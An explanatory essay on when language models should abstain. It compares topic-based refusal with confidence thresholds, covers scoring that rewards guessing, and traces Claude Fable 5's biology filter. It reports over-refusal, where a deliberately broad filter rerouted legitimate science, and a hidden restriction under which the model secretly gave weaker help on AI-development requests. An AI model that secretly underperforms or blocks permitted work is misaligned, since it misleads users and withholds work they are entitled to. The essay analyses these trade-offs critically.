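# Refusing by topic or abstaining when unsure: how to decide when a language model should not answer

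## What abstention is, and two ways to decide when

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces a fluent reply to almost anything a user types. Some of those replies are wrong and others would help someone do harm, so developers give their systems ways to hold back. Researchers call it abstention when a system does not give the answer asked for, whatever the reason. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, counts flat refusals, replies such as "I don't know", and cautious answers that come with a disclaimer. It excludes replies that ignore the question or answer a different one, which it treats as failures to follow instructions.

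A designer can use a topic rule or a confidence rule to decide when the system should abstain. A topic rule makes the system refuse any request whose subject category is on a barred list. A confidence rule makes it abstain when the estimated probability that its answer is correct is too low.

Suppose a vaccine researcher asks a model how to grow a particular virus in the laboratory, and the model would answer correctly. Someone else asks for the birthday of a little-known computer scientist, and the model would guess. Under a topic rule that bars virology, the model would refuse the first request and guess at the second, whereas under a confidence rule it would answer the first and abstain on the second.

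Both requests have close counterparts in practice. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's Claude Fable 5 model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic nevertheless withholds the model's help on virology because it regards such requests as dual-use, meaning that the answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic uses a fallback, which passes a blocked request to a less capable model, here Claude Opus 5, rather than refusing it outright.

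The birthday example comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Facts like this follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out, and the paper derives a minimum rate for the resulting errors. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after that training.

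### Category, correctness and answerability

Whether a request concerns virology depends only on the request, but whether the answer would be right also depends on the model, so a more capable model should pass a confidence rule more often. A topic rule, however, can be stricter for a more capable model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, an Anthropic help page from autumn 2026, explains that Opus 5 has no biology fallback, while the more capable Opus 5.5 does. Dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design are now rerouted from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 answers everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results.

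A topic rule may look like a plain list with no room for doubt, but something has to recognise the topic. That job usually falls to a topic classifier, a model that judges whether a request or reply belongs to a barred category. It produces a score, and the rule needs a threshold, the score at which it switches between answering and abstaining. Write *x* for the request and *y* for the model's draft reply. The rules then have nearly the same form:

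- Topic rule: abstain if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *s* is the classifier's score for the barred category.
- Confidence rule: abstain if *c*(*x*, *y*) < *θ*, where *c* is the estimated probability that the reply is correct.

The topic score can be wrong about a message's category, and the confidence score can be wrong about whether the model's answer is correct. A 99% score for virology doesn't measure whether the answer is right, and the message may not concern virology at all. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic deliberately set the classifier's boundary wide enough to catch almost all biology, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very probably harmless. In August 2026 the company rewrote its description of the category in finer detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

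Neither rule directly tests answerability, meaning whether a question has an answer given its premises and the information supplied with it. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, give the example "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" More than one film has that title, but no topic rule would bar the question, and a model may be quite sure of 2006. Other questions lack context ("What causes the symptoms?") or concern an unknowable future. A perfect estimate of correctness would catch many of these, since a question without an answer has no correct reply. Real confidence scores are less reliable here, and Wen and colleagues warn that answerability is hard to express as model confidence.

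Sometimes a model should abstain because the documents it has to answer from are flawed. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models on unreliable source material, calls this "epistemic refusal" and distinguishes it from "compliance refusal", which follows a policy. It also distinguishes both from gaps in what the model learned in training. A model that knows a subject well can still be given a contradictory document.

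### One formula for the three grounds

Wen and colleagues organise the field around the query, the model's knowledge and human values, and represent each with a function that takes values between 0 and 1. The query function *a*(*x*) measures how far the request *x* can be answered, *c*(*x*, *y*) is the model's confidence in its reply *y*, and *h* measures how well the request, alone or together with the reply, accords with human values. A refusal function *r* combines the three. The system abstains fully when *r* = 1, returns the reply when *r* = 0, and abstains partially at values in between.

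The value of *r* is 1 if any of the three functions is 0, and 0 if all three are 1. Otherwise, a connecting function *M* chosen by the designer determines *r*. The survey suggests weighted averages, logical operations or thresholds for *M*.

The choice of *M* matters because *M* decides every case in which no score is zero. Suppose the virology request scores *a* = 1, *c* = 0.95 and *h* = 0. The system abstains because one score is zero. Now suppose the birthday question scores *a* = 1, *c* = 0.2 and *h* = 1. If *M* is 1 minus the plain average, *r* comes to about 0.27, and the system leans towards answering a question that it will get wrong four times in five. The average lets the question's harmlessness offset the model's ignorance, whereas a separate threshold on *c* would have made the system abstain.

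In these terms, a confidence rule is a threshold on *c*, and a topic rule approximates *h* by treating subject matter as a sign of harm. The approximation is rough because the survey's human-values ground for abstaining includes questions that treat the model as a person, such as "Can you promise to keep my secrets?", which no list of subjects would identify.

### Where the two rules come from

The confidence rule comes from pattern recognition, where a program sorts inputs such as images into classes. Engineers added a reject option, an extra output meaning "no decision". *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow, whose rule derives the threshold from how harmful errors and rejections are. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) says the reject option has been studied since at least 1970 and distinguishes ambiguity rejection,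 where the input lies where the classes overlap, from novelty rejection, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. The *Casino Royale* question resembles an ambiguous input, and the obscure birthday is closer to a novel one.

The field was later named selective prediction. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern neural networks by pairing an existing classifier with a selection function, which accepts an input only if its confidence score reaches a threshold. The method uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the classifier alone was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With the selection function, its error rate on the images it accepted was guaranteed to be at most 1%, with 99.9% probability, and it still labelled more than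 78% of the images. Conformal methods also use labelled examples to set a threshold with a stated error guarantee, without assuming a particular data distribution.

Topic rules in chatbots have a different origin. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, a study from Facebook AI Research, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) chose politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sexual content and relationships as subjects to avoid. They trained a classifier on Reddit discussions of each subject. When it flagged a message from the user or the chatbot, the chatbot could give a canned reply that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." The reply expressed uncertainty, although nobody had measured any. Medical advice was on the list partly because wrong advice is dangerous, which makes the topic a substitute for low confidence. *Assessing Political Prudence of Open-domain Chatbots* (2021)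 described this "topic avoidance" as the strategy in use for politics and other sensitive subjects, and objected that it left open how a chatbot should discuss politics.

For offensive language, Xu and colleagues also tried training the model itself to deflect, without a separate filter. They did this by replacing the target replies in the training data with a change of subject. Today's safety-trained chat models also learn to refuse during training. In August 2025, OpenAI moved away from binary refusal when it introduced "safe-completions" with its GPT-5 models. It argued that binary refusal handles dual-use requests badly, because an answer may be safe in outline but dangerous in detail. OpenAI now trains these models to produce safe output instead of classifying users' intentions into two categories.

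The two lines of work developed largely separately, but the behaviours they produce overlap inside the models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt to decline for lack of knowledge, one to decline for safety, and a harmless, answerable counterpart to each. They measured how internal activity in six models shifted between each prompt and its counterpart. The knowledge shift and the safety shift pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 means identical, 0 unrelated).

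The overlap was uneven. A detector that Son and colleagues trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. The study kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so results could differ for borderline requests. Itai and colleagues also found a causal link in the small model Qwen3-4B, where strengthening the internal direction for one ground of abstention changed how often the model abstained on the others. Anyone who trains a model to refuse on one ground should therefore check whether its abstention on other grounds has changed.

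### Ten questions and five measures

Ten invented test questions are enough to define the standard measures. For each question, the table gives the model's confidence in its answer, whether that answer would be right, and whether a virology classifier flags the request.

| Question | Confidence | Answer | Flagged as virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing a virus for a vaccine | 95% | Right | Yes |
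| Boiling point of water | 95% | Right | No |
| How vaccines work, for school | 90% | Right | Yes, by mistake |
| Capital of Australia | 90% | Right | No |
| Source of a famous quotation | 85% | Wrong | No |
| Year a large bridge opened | 75% | Right | No |
| Rule of a card game | 60% | Right | No |
| Population of a small town | 50% | Wrong | No |
| Plot of a minor novel | 40% | Right | No |
| An obscure birthday | 20% | Wrong | No |

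Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With no abstention rule, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. A confidence threshold of 55% lowers coverage to 70% and leaves one error in seven answers, a selective risk of about 14%. Raising the threshold to 80% increases the risk to 20%, because it removes the correct answers about the bridge and the card game but keeps the misattributed quotation. A threshold of 90% removes all the errors but leaves only four of the ten answers. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to handle this trade-off. One is to fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, and the other is to fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk.

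The topic rule declines the two flagged requests, both of which the model would have answered correctly. Coverage is 80%, and selective risk rises from 30% with no rule to 37.5%, or three wrong answers in eight. Topic rules exist to prevent harm, and selective risk counts only mistakes, so this increase is not an argument against them.

Over-refusal means declining a request that should have been answered. The 55% threshold leads to one over-refusal, on the minor novel, and the topic rule leads to over-refusal on the school question. An answer key can't determine whether the topic rule also over-refuses the vaccine researcher's request, because that depends on who is asking and how much risk the developer will accept.

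A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The ten confidences average 70% and seven of the ten answers are right, so confidence and accuracy match overall. A proper check compares them at each level of confidence, which requires far more than ten answers.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here, the 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones form 21 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81. The same measure works for a topic classifier, with barred and permitted requests in place of right and wrong answers.

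A confidence score can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and vice versa. Halving every confidence in the table would ruin the calibration but preserve the order, so a threshold of 27.5% would select the same seven questions as before. This is why Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that a score rank well. Giving every question 70% instead would make confidence match overall accuracy exactly, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5, and no threshold could separate the birthday question from the boiling point question.

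Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, ran into a version of this problem when they trained models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of a set of math problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its individual choices were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. A version trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct choice chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

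These figures also all depend on the questions asked. A threshold that works on general knowledge may do badly on legal queries or on next year's news. Researchers use the term distribution shift when the questions in use differ from those a rule was tuned on. It can make a topic classifier less reliable as easily as it can a confidence score.

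## Working out what an error and a refusal cost

The choice between a confidence threshold of 55% and one of 90% depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. On the ten invented questions, the lower threshold gives six right answers and one wrong one, while the higher gives four right answers and none wrong. Someone preparing for a pub quiz might accept the wrong answer to get two more right ones, but a pharmacist would want the higher threshold.

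### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). Answering beats abstaining only if this is above zero, which rearranges to:

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the threshold for the confidence rule. A designer who thinks a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good would set *L* = 9 and get a threshold of 0.9.

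| Penalty *L* | Threshold | Expected score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1 |
| 99 | 99% | −19 |

With a penalty of 1, the 55% threshold scores 5 points on the ten questions and the 90% threshold scores 4. With a penalty of 9, the 55% threshold scores −3 and the 90% threshold still scores 4.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, connect these scores to coverage and selective risk. They rescale the payoffs to 1 − *θ* for a right answer, −*θ* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where *θ* is the threshold. This doesn't change the decision whether to answer, and the average score becomes coverage × (1 − selective risk − *θ*). A system therefore scores better than always abstaining only if the accuracy of the answers it gives is above *θ*. On the ten questions,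 the 55% threshold gives an accuracy of 86%, which is below the 90% needed when *L* = 9, so the score is negative.

C.-K. Chow reached the same rule decades earlier, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's model as having one cost for misclassifying an input and another for rejecting it. The best policy rejects an input when the expected cost of predicting exceeds the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *d*, predicting costs 1 − *p* on average, so the classifier should reject when 1 − *p* > *d*. In points, an abstention scores 1 less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + *L* less, so *d* = 1/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 9 therefore makes a refusal a tenth as costly as an error.

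Chow's result assumes that the true probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* tested the rule on remote-sensing images and found that it does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class. By analogy, the designer of a language model could require higher confidence before the model answers in subjects where it tends to be overconfident.

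### Grading that makes guessing pay

When *L* = 0, the threshold is also 0, so any answer with some chance of being right beats an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks grade models this way, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an error or "I don't know". Developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods, so they favour models that guess. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks in the paper's review gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its grading guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than a reply with factual errors.

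The pressure to answer is most direct when a developer also trains on the benchmark. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a response without the correct number gets no reward.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but a penalty of 0.1 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports similar reversals on a public leaderboard at penalties below 1. A leaderboard with a single fixed penalty therefore shows only one of several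 possible rankings.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". For example, a question might include an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2.) Some human exams work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

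To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this simple method for reducing errors lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Grok 4 falling from 0.49 to 0.36. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the method raised all four scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who wants a high score would therefore adopt the method only under the second scheme. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

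### Do models respond to a stated price?

Later tests suggest that stating the penalty often has little effect. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although it should have increased. Without the line, some models declined questions at a low threshold but answered them at a higher one, which could not happen if they applied the threshold consistently. Up to 40% of a model's questions showed this kind of inconsistency.

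The models seem to have reacted to the mention of abstaining and ignored how it was scored. Results from *I-CALM* (2026) are consistent with this. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini answered more selectively when the prompt offered a reward for abstaining, but the size of the reward mattered much less. In one set of results, coverage was 88% with no reward, 77% with a reward of 0.2 and 76% with a reward of 0.4.

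Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that models kept answering almost everything. The researchers then applied the threshold *L*/(1 + *L*) themselves to the confidence each model reported. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score a system would get by never answering. The improvement may have come from abstaining more often rather than from abstaining on the right questions.

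These experiments used small models or models released by early 2026, and newer models may follow a stated penalty better. A designer still has good reason to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon notes that this guarantees that raising the threshold never increases coverage, although it can't guarantee that the confidence scores are reliable.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) questions how much of the problem is due to incentives. Kalai and colleagues attribute false answers to both missing knowledge and rewarded guessing, but they don't separate the two by experiment. The benefit of better scoring depends on how many errors come from guesses the model could have avoided.

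Some evaluators now penalize errors. The testing firm Artificial Analysis built *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to discourage guessing. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and one error cancels one right answer, which corresponds to *L* = 1. The firm later added the test to its Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, and dropped the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports. Accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the November 2026 index and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to Raschka in *AA Intelligence Index*, so the larger of the two components still rewards guessing.

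*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that answer from retrieved documents, used a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%. It didn't tell the systems about the penalty, because it aimed to measure how products behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues accept that hidden scoring is closer to everyday use, since people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

### When a right answer does the harm

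The calculation so far assumes that a right answer is worth having. If the request is for help growing a dangerous virus, a right answer benefits most of the people who ask but could equip a few of them to do great harm. Suppose a share *q* of askers would misuse a correct answer and each would do harm *H* on average, while each honest asker would gain a benefit *B*. The expected value of giving a correct answer is then:

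(1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*

This is zero when *q* = *B*/(*B* + *H*) and negative for any larger share. If *H* is 10,000 times *B*, the break-even share is about 1 in 10,000. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrations, not estimates for any real subject.

Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 askers would misuse the answer, and that wrong answers do neither good nor harm. A model that is right half the time helps 499 honest askers and one misuser, for a net loss of 9,501*B*. A model that is right 95% of the time provides about 948*B* of benefit and does 19,000*B* of harm, so the net loss almost doubles to 18,052*B*. In general, the expected value per request is *p*[(1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*]. When the part in brackets is negative, a more accurate model causes a larger net loss.

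A confidence rule makes the wrong choice in this situation. The model abstains when its reply would have been useless to the misuser, and it answers when the reply would work. A better confidence score makes this worse, because it identifies the working answers more reliably.

In practice wrong answers also hurt honest users. If each one costs an honest user *LB*, the value of answering becomes:

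*p*[(1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*] − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*LB*

When nobody would misuse the answer, *q* = 0 and the formula reduces to the confidence rule. As *q* rises, so does the confidence required to answer, until it reaches 100% at the break-even share. With *L* = 9 and *H* = 10,000*B*, for example, the threshold is 90% if no askers would misuse the answer and about 95% if 1 in 20,000 would. Above the break-even share, neither term in the formula can be positive, so the model should not answer, however confident it is.

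Counting the harm from errors also shows that greater accuracy does not always increase the loss. With the same numbers, if the share of misusers is between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, greater accuracy reduces the loss because honest users get fewer errors. The system should still decline in this range, since answering produces a loss at every level of accuracy. Above about 1 in 1,000, greater accuracy increases the loss.

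### Errors in permitted subjects

A topic rule fails in the opposite way, by letting through every answer outside the barred subjects, however likely it is to be wrong. On the ten questions, with a penalty of 9, the virology rule scores −22, slightly worse than the −20 from having no rule, because it removes only right answers. SimpleQA shows the same weakness on real questions. One asks in which years the Mexican leader Santa Anna was vice president. No designer would bar that subject, yet o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions wrong.

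A designer could bar the subjects with the most errors, but that would also discard good answers. In a hypothetical subject, the model has a 98% chance of being right on half the questions and a 62% chance on the other half. With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, answering everything loses an average of 1 point per question, and barring the subject scores 0. With a 90% confidence threshold, the model would answer only the first half and average 0.4 points per question across the whole subject, assuming its confidence scores are accurate.

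### How far anyone can know the numbers

A developer can estimate how often a model is right by checking its answers against an answer key. The share of askers who would misuse a right answer is much harder to measure, because the developer sees the request but not what the person does with the reply, and people who plan harm have reason to hide it. Even if the developer could find out what each person did, it would have to investigate about 30,000 askers at random and find no misuse to be 95% confident that misusers make up less than 1 in 10,000. The share can also change in response to the developer's rule for refusing, since a company that answers what its competitors refuse may attract the people they turned away.

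The harm is uncertain because it is often a very small probability multiplied by very large damage. Suppose a correct answer gives a misuser an extra one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10,000, and if the answer is worth $1 to an honest user, the break-even share is about 1 in 10,000. If the extra chance is one in 100,000, the break-even share drops to about 1 in 100,000. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of an event that has never happened. Both *B* and *H* should also count only what the answer adds to what the asker could find elsewhere, so both may be small for a fact in every textbook.

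The penalty *L* is uncertain too. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base penalties on real-world harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than overstating how many people an elevator can carry.

Rough estimates can be enough for a decision. If every plausible estimate of *q* is above 1 in 1,000 and the break-even share is 1 in 10,000, the designer can bar the subject without an exact figure. If the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even share, it may help to divide the subject into narrower categories. A school question about vaccines and a request for a virus-growing protocol both concern virology, but they differ so much in *q*, *B* and *H* that an average of the two would be inaccurate for both.

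The choice of rule therefore depends on whether wrong or correct answers cause the harm, and on whether that harm is concentrated in particular subjects. Neither rule works when the harm comes from correct answers and is spread across subjects. For example, someone who wants a stranger's home address, or a more persuasive version of a fraudulent email, may be asking about an ordinary subject on which the model is reliable. The system then has to judge the purpose of the request or the content of the reply.

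| | Harm concentrated in a subject | Harm spread across subjects |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers cause the harm** | Confidence rule with a higher threshold in that subject (drug doses) | Confidence rule everywhere (obscure birthdays, invented citations) |
| **Right answers cause the harm** | Topic rule (growing a dangerous virus) | Neither rule is enough (fraudulent emails, a stranger's address) |

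## Writing a topic rule and building the filter that applies it

Companies bar topics for legal, political and commercial reasons as well as to prevent harm. A designer should write down the reason first, because the reason affects how the system should handle blocked requests.

### Reasons for barring a subject

Claude Fable 5 has a biology filter because the topic can be dangerous. Falling back to a weaker model suits this case, since that model can help an honest user but lacks the skills a weapon-maker would need.

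A budgeting app might refuse to say which shares to buy because many countries let only authorised firms give personal investment advice. Falling back to a weaker model wouldn't help, because the company would be just as liable for that model's recommendation.

Governments can also push a company to block more. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same and considered this routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests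 more often during ordinary coding.

Sometimes a subject is outside a product's purpose. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a civics tutor that should answer factual questions about an election but refuse to produce targeted political manipulation. A general assistant built on the same model might need a different boundary.

Safety and commercial reasons for a filter can overlap. Fable 5 has a filter against distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic says distillation is dangerous because the copy could reach the public without safeguards, but the filter also protects the company's product.

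### Drawing the line inside the subject

A subject's name is too vague to serve as a rule. "No virology" leaves unclear whether a model may explain to a school class how vaccines work. Anthropic writes its boundary as a "constitution", a set of rules that separates content its classifier should block from content it should allow. The table gives three boundaries, the first from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and its August 2026 announcement, the second from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, and the third from the civics example.

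| Subject | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Laboratory results, symptoms, biology lessons | Much of virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design |
| Cybersecurity | Finding vulnerabilities in software | Writing exploits, penetration testing, scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities |
| Elections | Factual questions, neutral summaries | Propaganda, targeted persuasion |

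The biology boundary depends mostly on the subject, while the cybersecurity boundary depends on the task. Fable 5.1 will look for a flaw in a program but won't write the code to exploit it. Scans of compiled programs are an exception, probably because a program's owner usually has the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version.

Ready-made filters may not fit the boundary a designer wants. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that the elections category in LlamaGuard-3, a widely used safety classifier, covers only false information about electoral systems and processes. A civics tutor that relied on it would not be protected against requests for manipulative campaign messages.

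### Four ways to apply the rule

The simplest mechanism is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The designer can change it in minutes and needs no training data. However, the same model has to both follow the rule and respond to a user who may be trying to make it break the rule. The prompt also produces no score, so the designer has no threshold to adjust.

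Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, while the model runs. The designer first records the activations for some prompts that the model refuses and for similar ones that it answers. Subtracting the average for the answered prompts from the average for the refused ones gives a refusal direction, *v*. The system then replaces an activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, and a larger *α* makes refusal more likely.

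Adding *v* to every request would increase refusals in all subjects, so a topic rule also needs a detector that turns the steering on only for the subjects it covers. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. Because refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge overlap inside models, steering towards one could also increase the other.

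Fine-tuning builds the rule into the model. The developer collects requests, pairs each with the desired refusal or answer, and adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more likely. The model then needs no extra computation to apply the rule. But changing the rule requires more training, and the model can start refusing requests on subjects the developer never meant to bar.

A separate classifier scores the request, the reply or both. The developer can retrain it or move the threshold without changing the main model, but running it takes extra compute. Splitting the check into two stages can reduce that compute. On Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe (a classifier that reads the model's internal activations) checks every request and passes anything it flags to a second model, which judges the input and output.

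Suppose, using invented figures, that the probe flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of innocent ones, and that the second model confirms 96% of the flagged harmful requests and 20% of the flagged innocent ones. Together they catch about 95% of harmful requests and block 1% of innocent ones, while the second model reads only about 5% of the traffic. This is why it is acceptable for a first stage that uses little compute to raise many false alarms.

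Developers can combine these mechanisms. Anthropic also trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a harmless message can trigger a fallback if an attached document discusses a barred topic.

### Rare harm and the safety margin

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose 100 requests in every million are harmful, and a classifier detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 innocent ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are innocent.

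A designer worried about the five missed requests can lower the threshold. The filter then blocks more requests that are probably harmless, which widens the safety margin. The table compares widening the margin with improving the classifier, again using invented rates.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Innocent requests blocked | Innocent requests blocked per harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
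| Original (95% detection, 1% false alarms) | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Wider margin (99% detection, 5% false alarms) | 99 | 49,995 | 505 |
| Better classifier (95% detection, 0.1% false alarms) | 95 | 1,000 | 11 |

The wider margin catches four more harmful requests and blocks 39,996 more innocent ones, or about 10,000 for each extra catch. If one misuse does 10,000 times as much harm as answering an innocent request does good, the change roughly breaks even. The table's average of 505 per catch makes the wider margin look far more worthwhile than it is, because it includes the 95 harmful requests that the original filter already caught.

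A developer that uses a fallback can justify a wider margin than one that refuses outright. If the weaker model gives honest users four-fifths of the benefit and gives misusers no useful help, each false alarm loses only a fifth as much benefit as a refusal would. The wider margin is then worthwhile if one misuse does more than about 2,000 times as much harm as an honest answer does good.

### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

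In 2025 Anthropic said it wanted its filter to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. By the time it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the company was no longer certain that blocking a small set of questions about biological weapons was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific tasks, and it was concerned that well-resourced groups might seek the model's help with very risky research.

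One test involved adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic hadn't trained them for this task, but its strongest models outperformed specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

At launch, Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers cybersecurity and distillation as well as biology, and it is a poor guide to how often any particular group of users triggered the filter. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and all of those sessions led to a fallback, the average could still be below 5%.

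Anthropic's main argument for starting with a broad filter was that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model by an estimated weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. It also argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that people with harmful aims know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A wide margin also offers some protection against evasion, because someone who gets past the edge of the filter may reach only harmless material.

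Anthropic expected complaints about the model's launch settings. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, called the settings "deliberately more conservative" and acknowledged that they would affect some legitimate scientific and security work. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery while sending many of the relevant questions to an older model.

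Another complaint concerned a hidden restriction. Anthropic's technical documentation said that the model would deliberately give less effective help with requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry". Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback, although Willison thought it should have stopped restricting these requests altogether. A hidden restriction can do more damage than a refusal because an honest user may rely on an answer without knowing that the system has weakened it.

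The August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the constitution and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

If the mix of requests stayed the same, Fable 5 now answers roughly 85 of every 100 requests that would have triggered a fallback at launch. The launch filter was therefore far broader than the one Anthropic settled on two months later. The improvement may have come partly from a narrower margin and partly from a classifier that distinguishes requests better. Only a better classifier reduces false alarms without letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic didn't publish the share of harmful requests that either version missed, so outsiders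 can't tell how much the change reduced protection.

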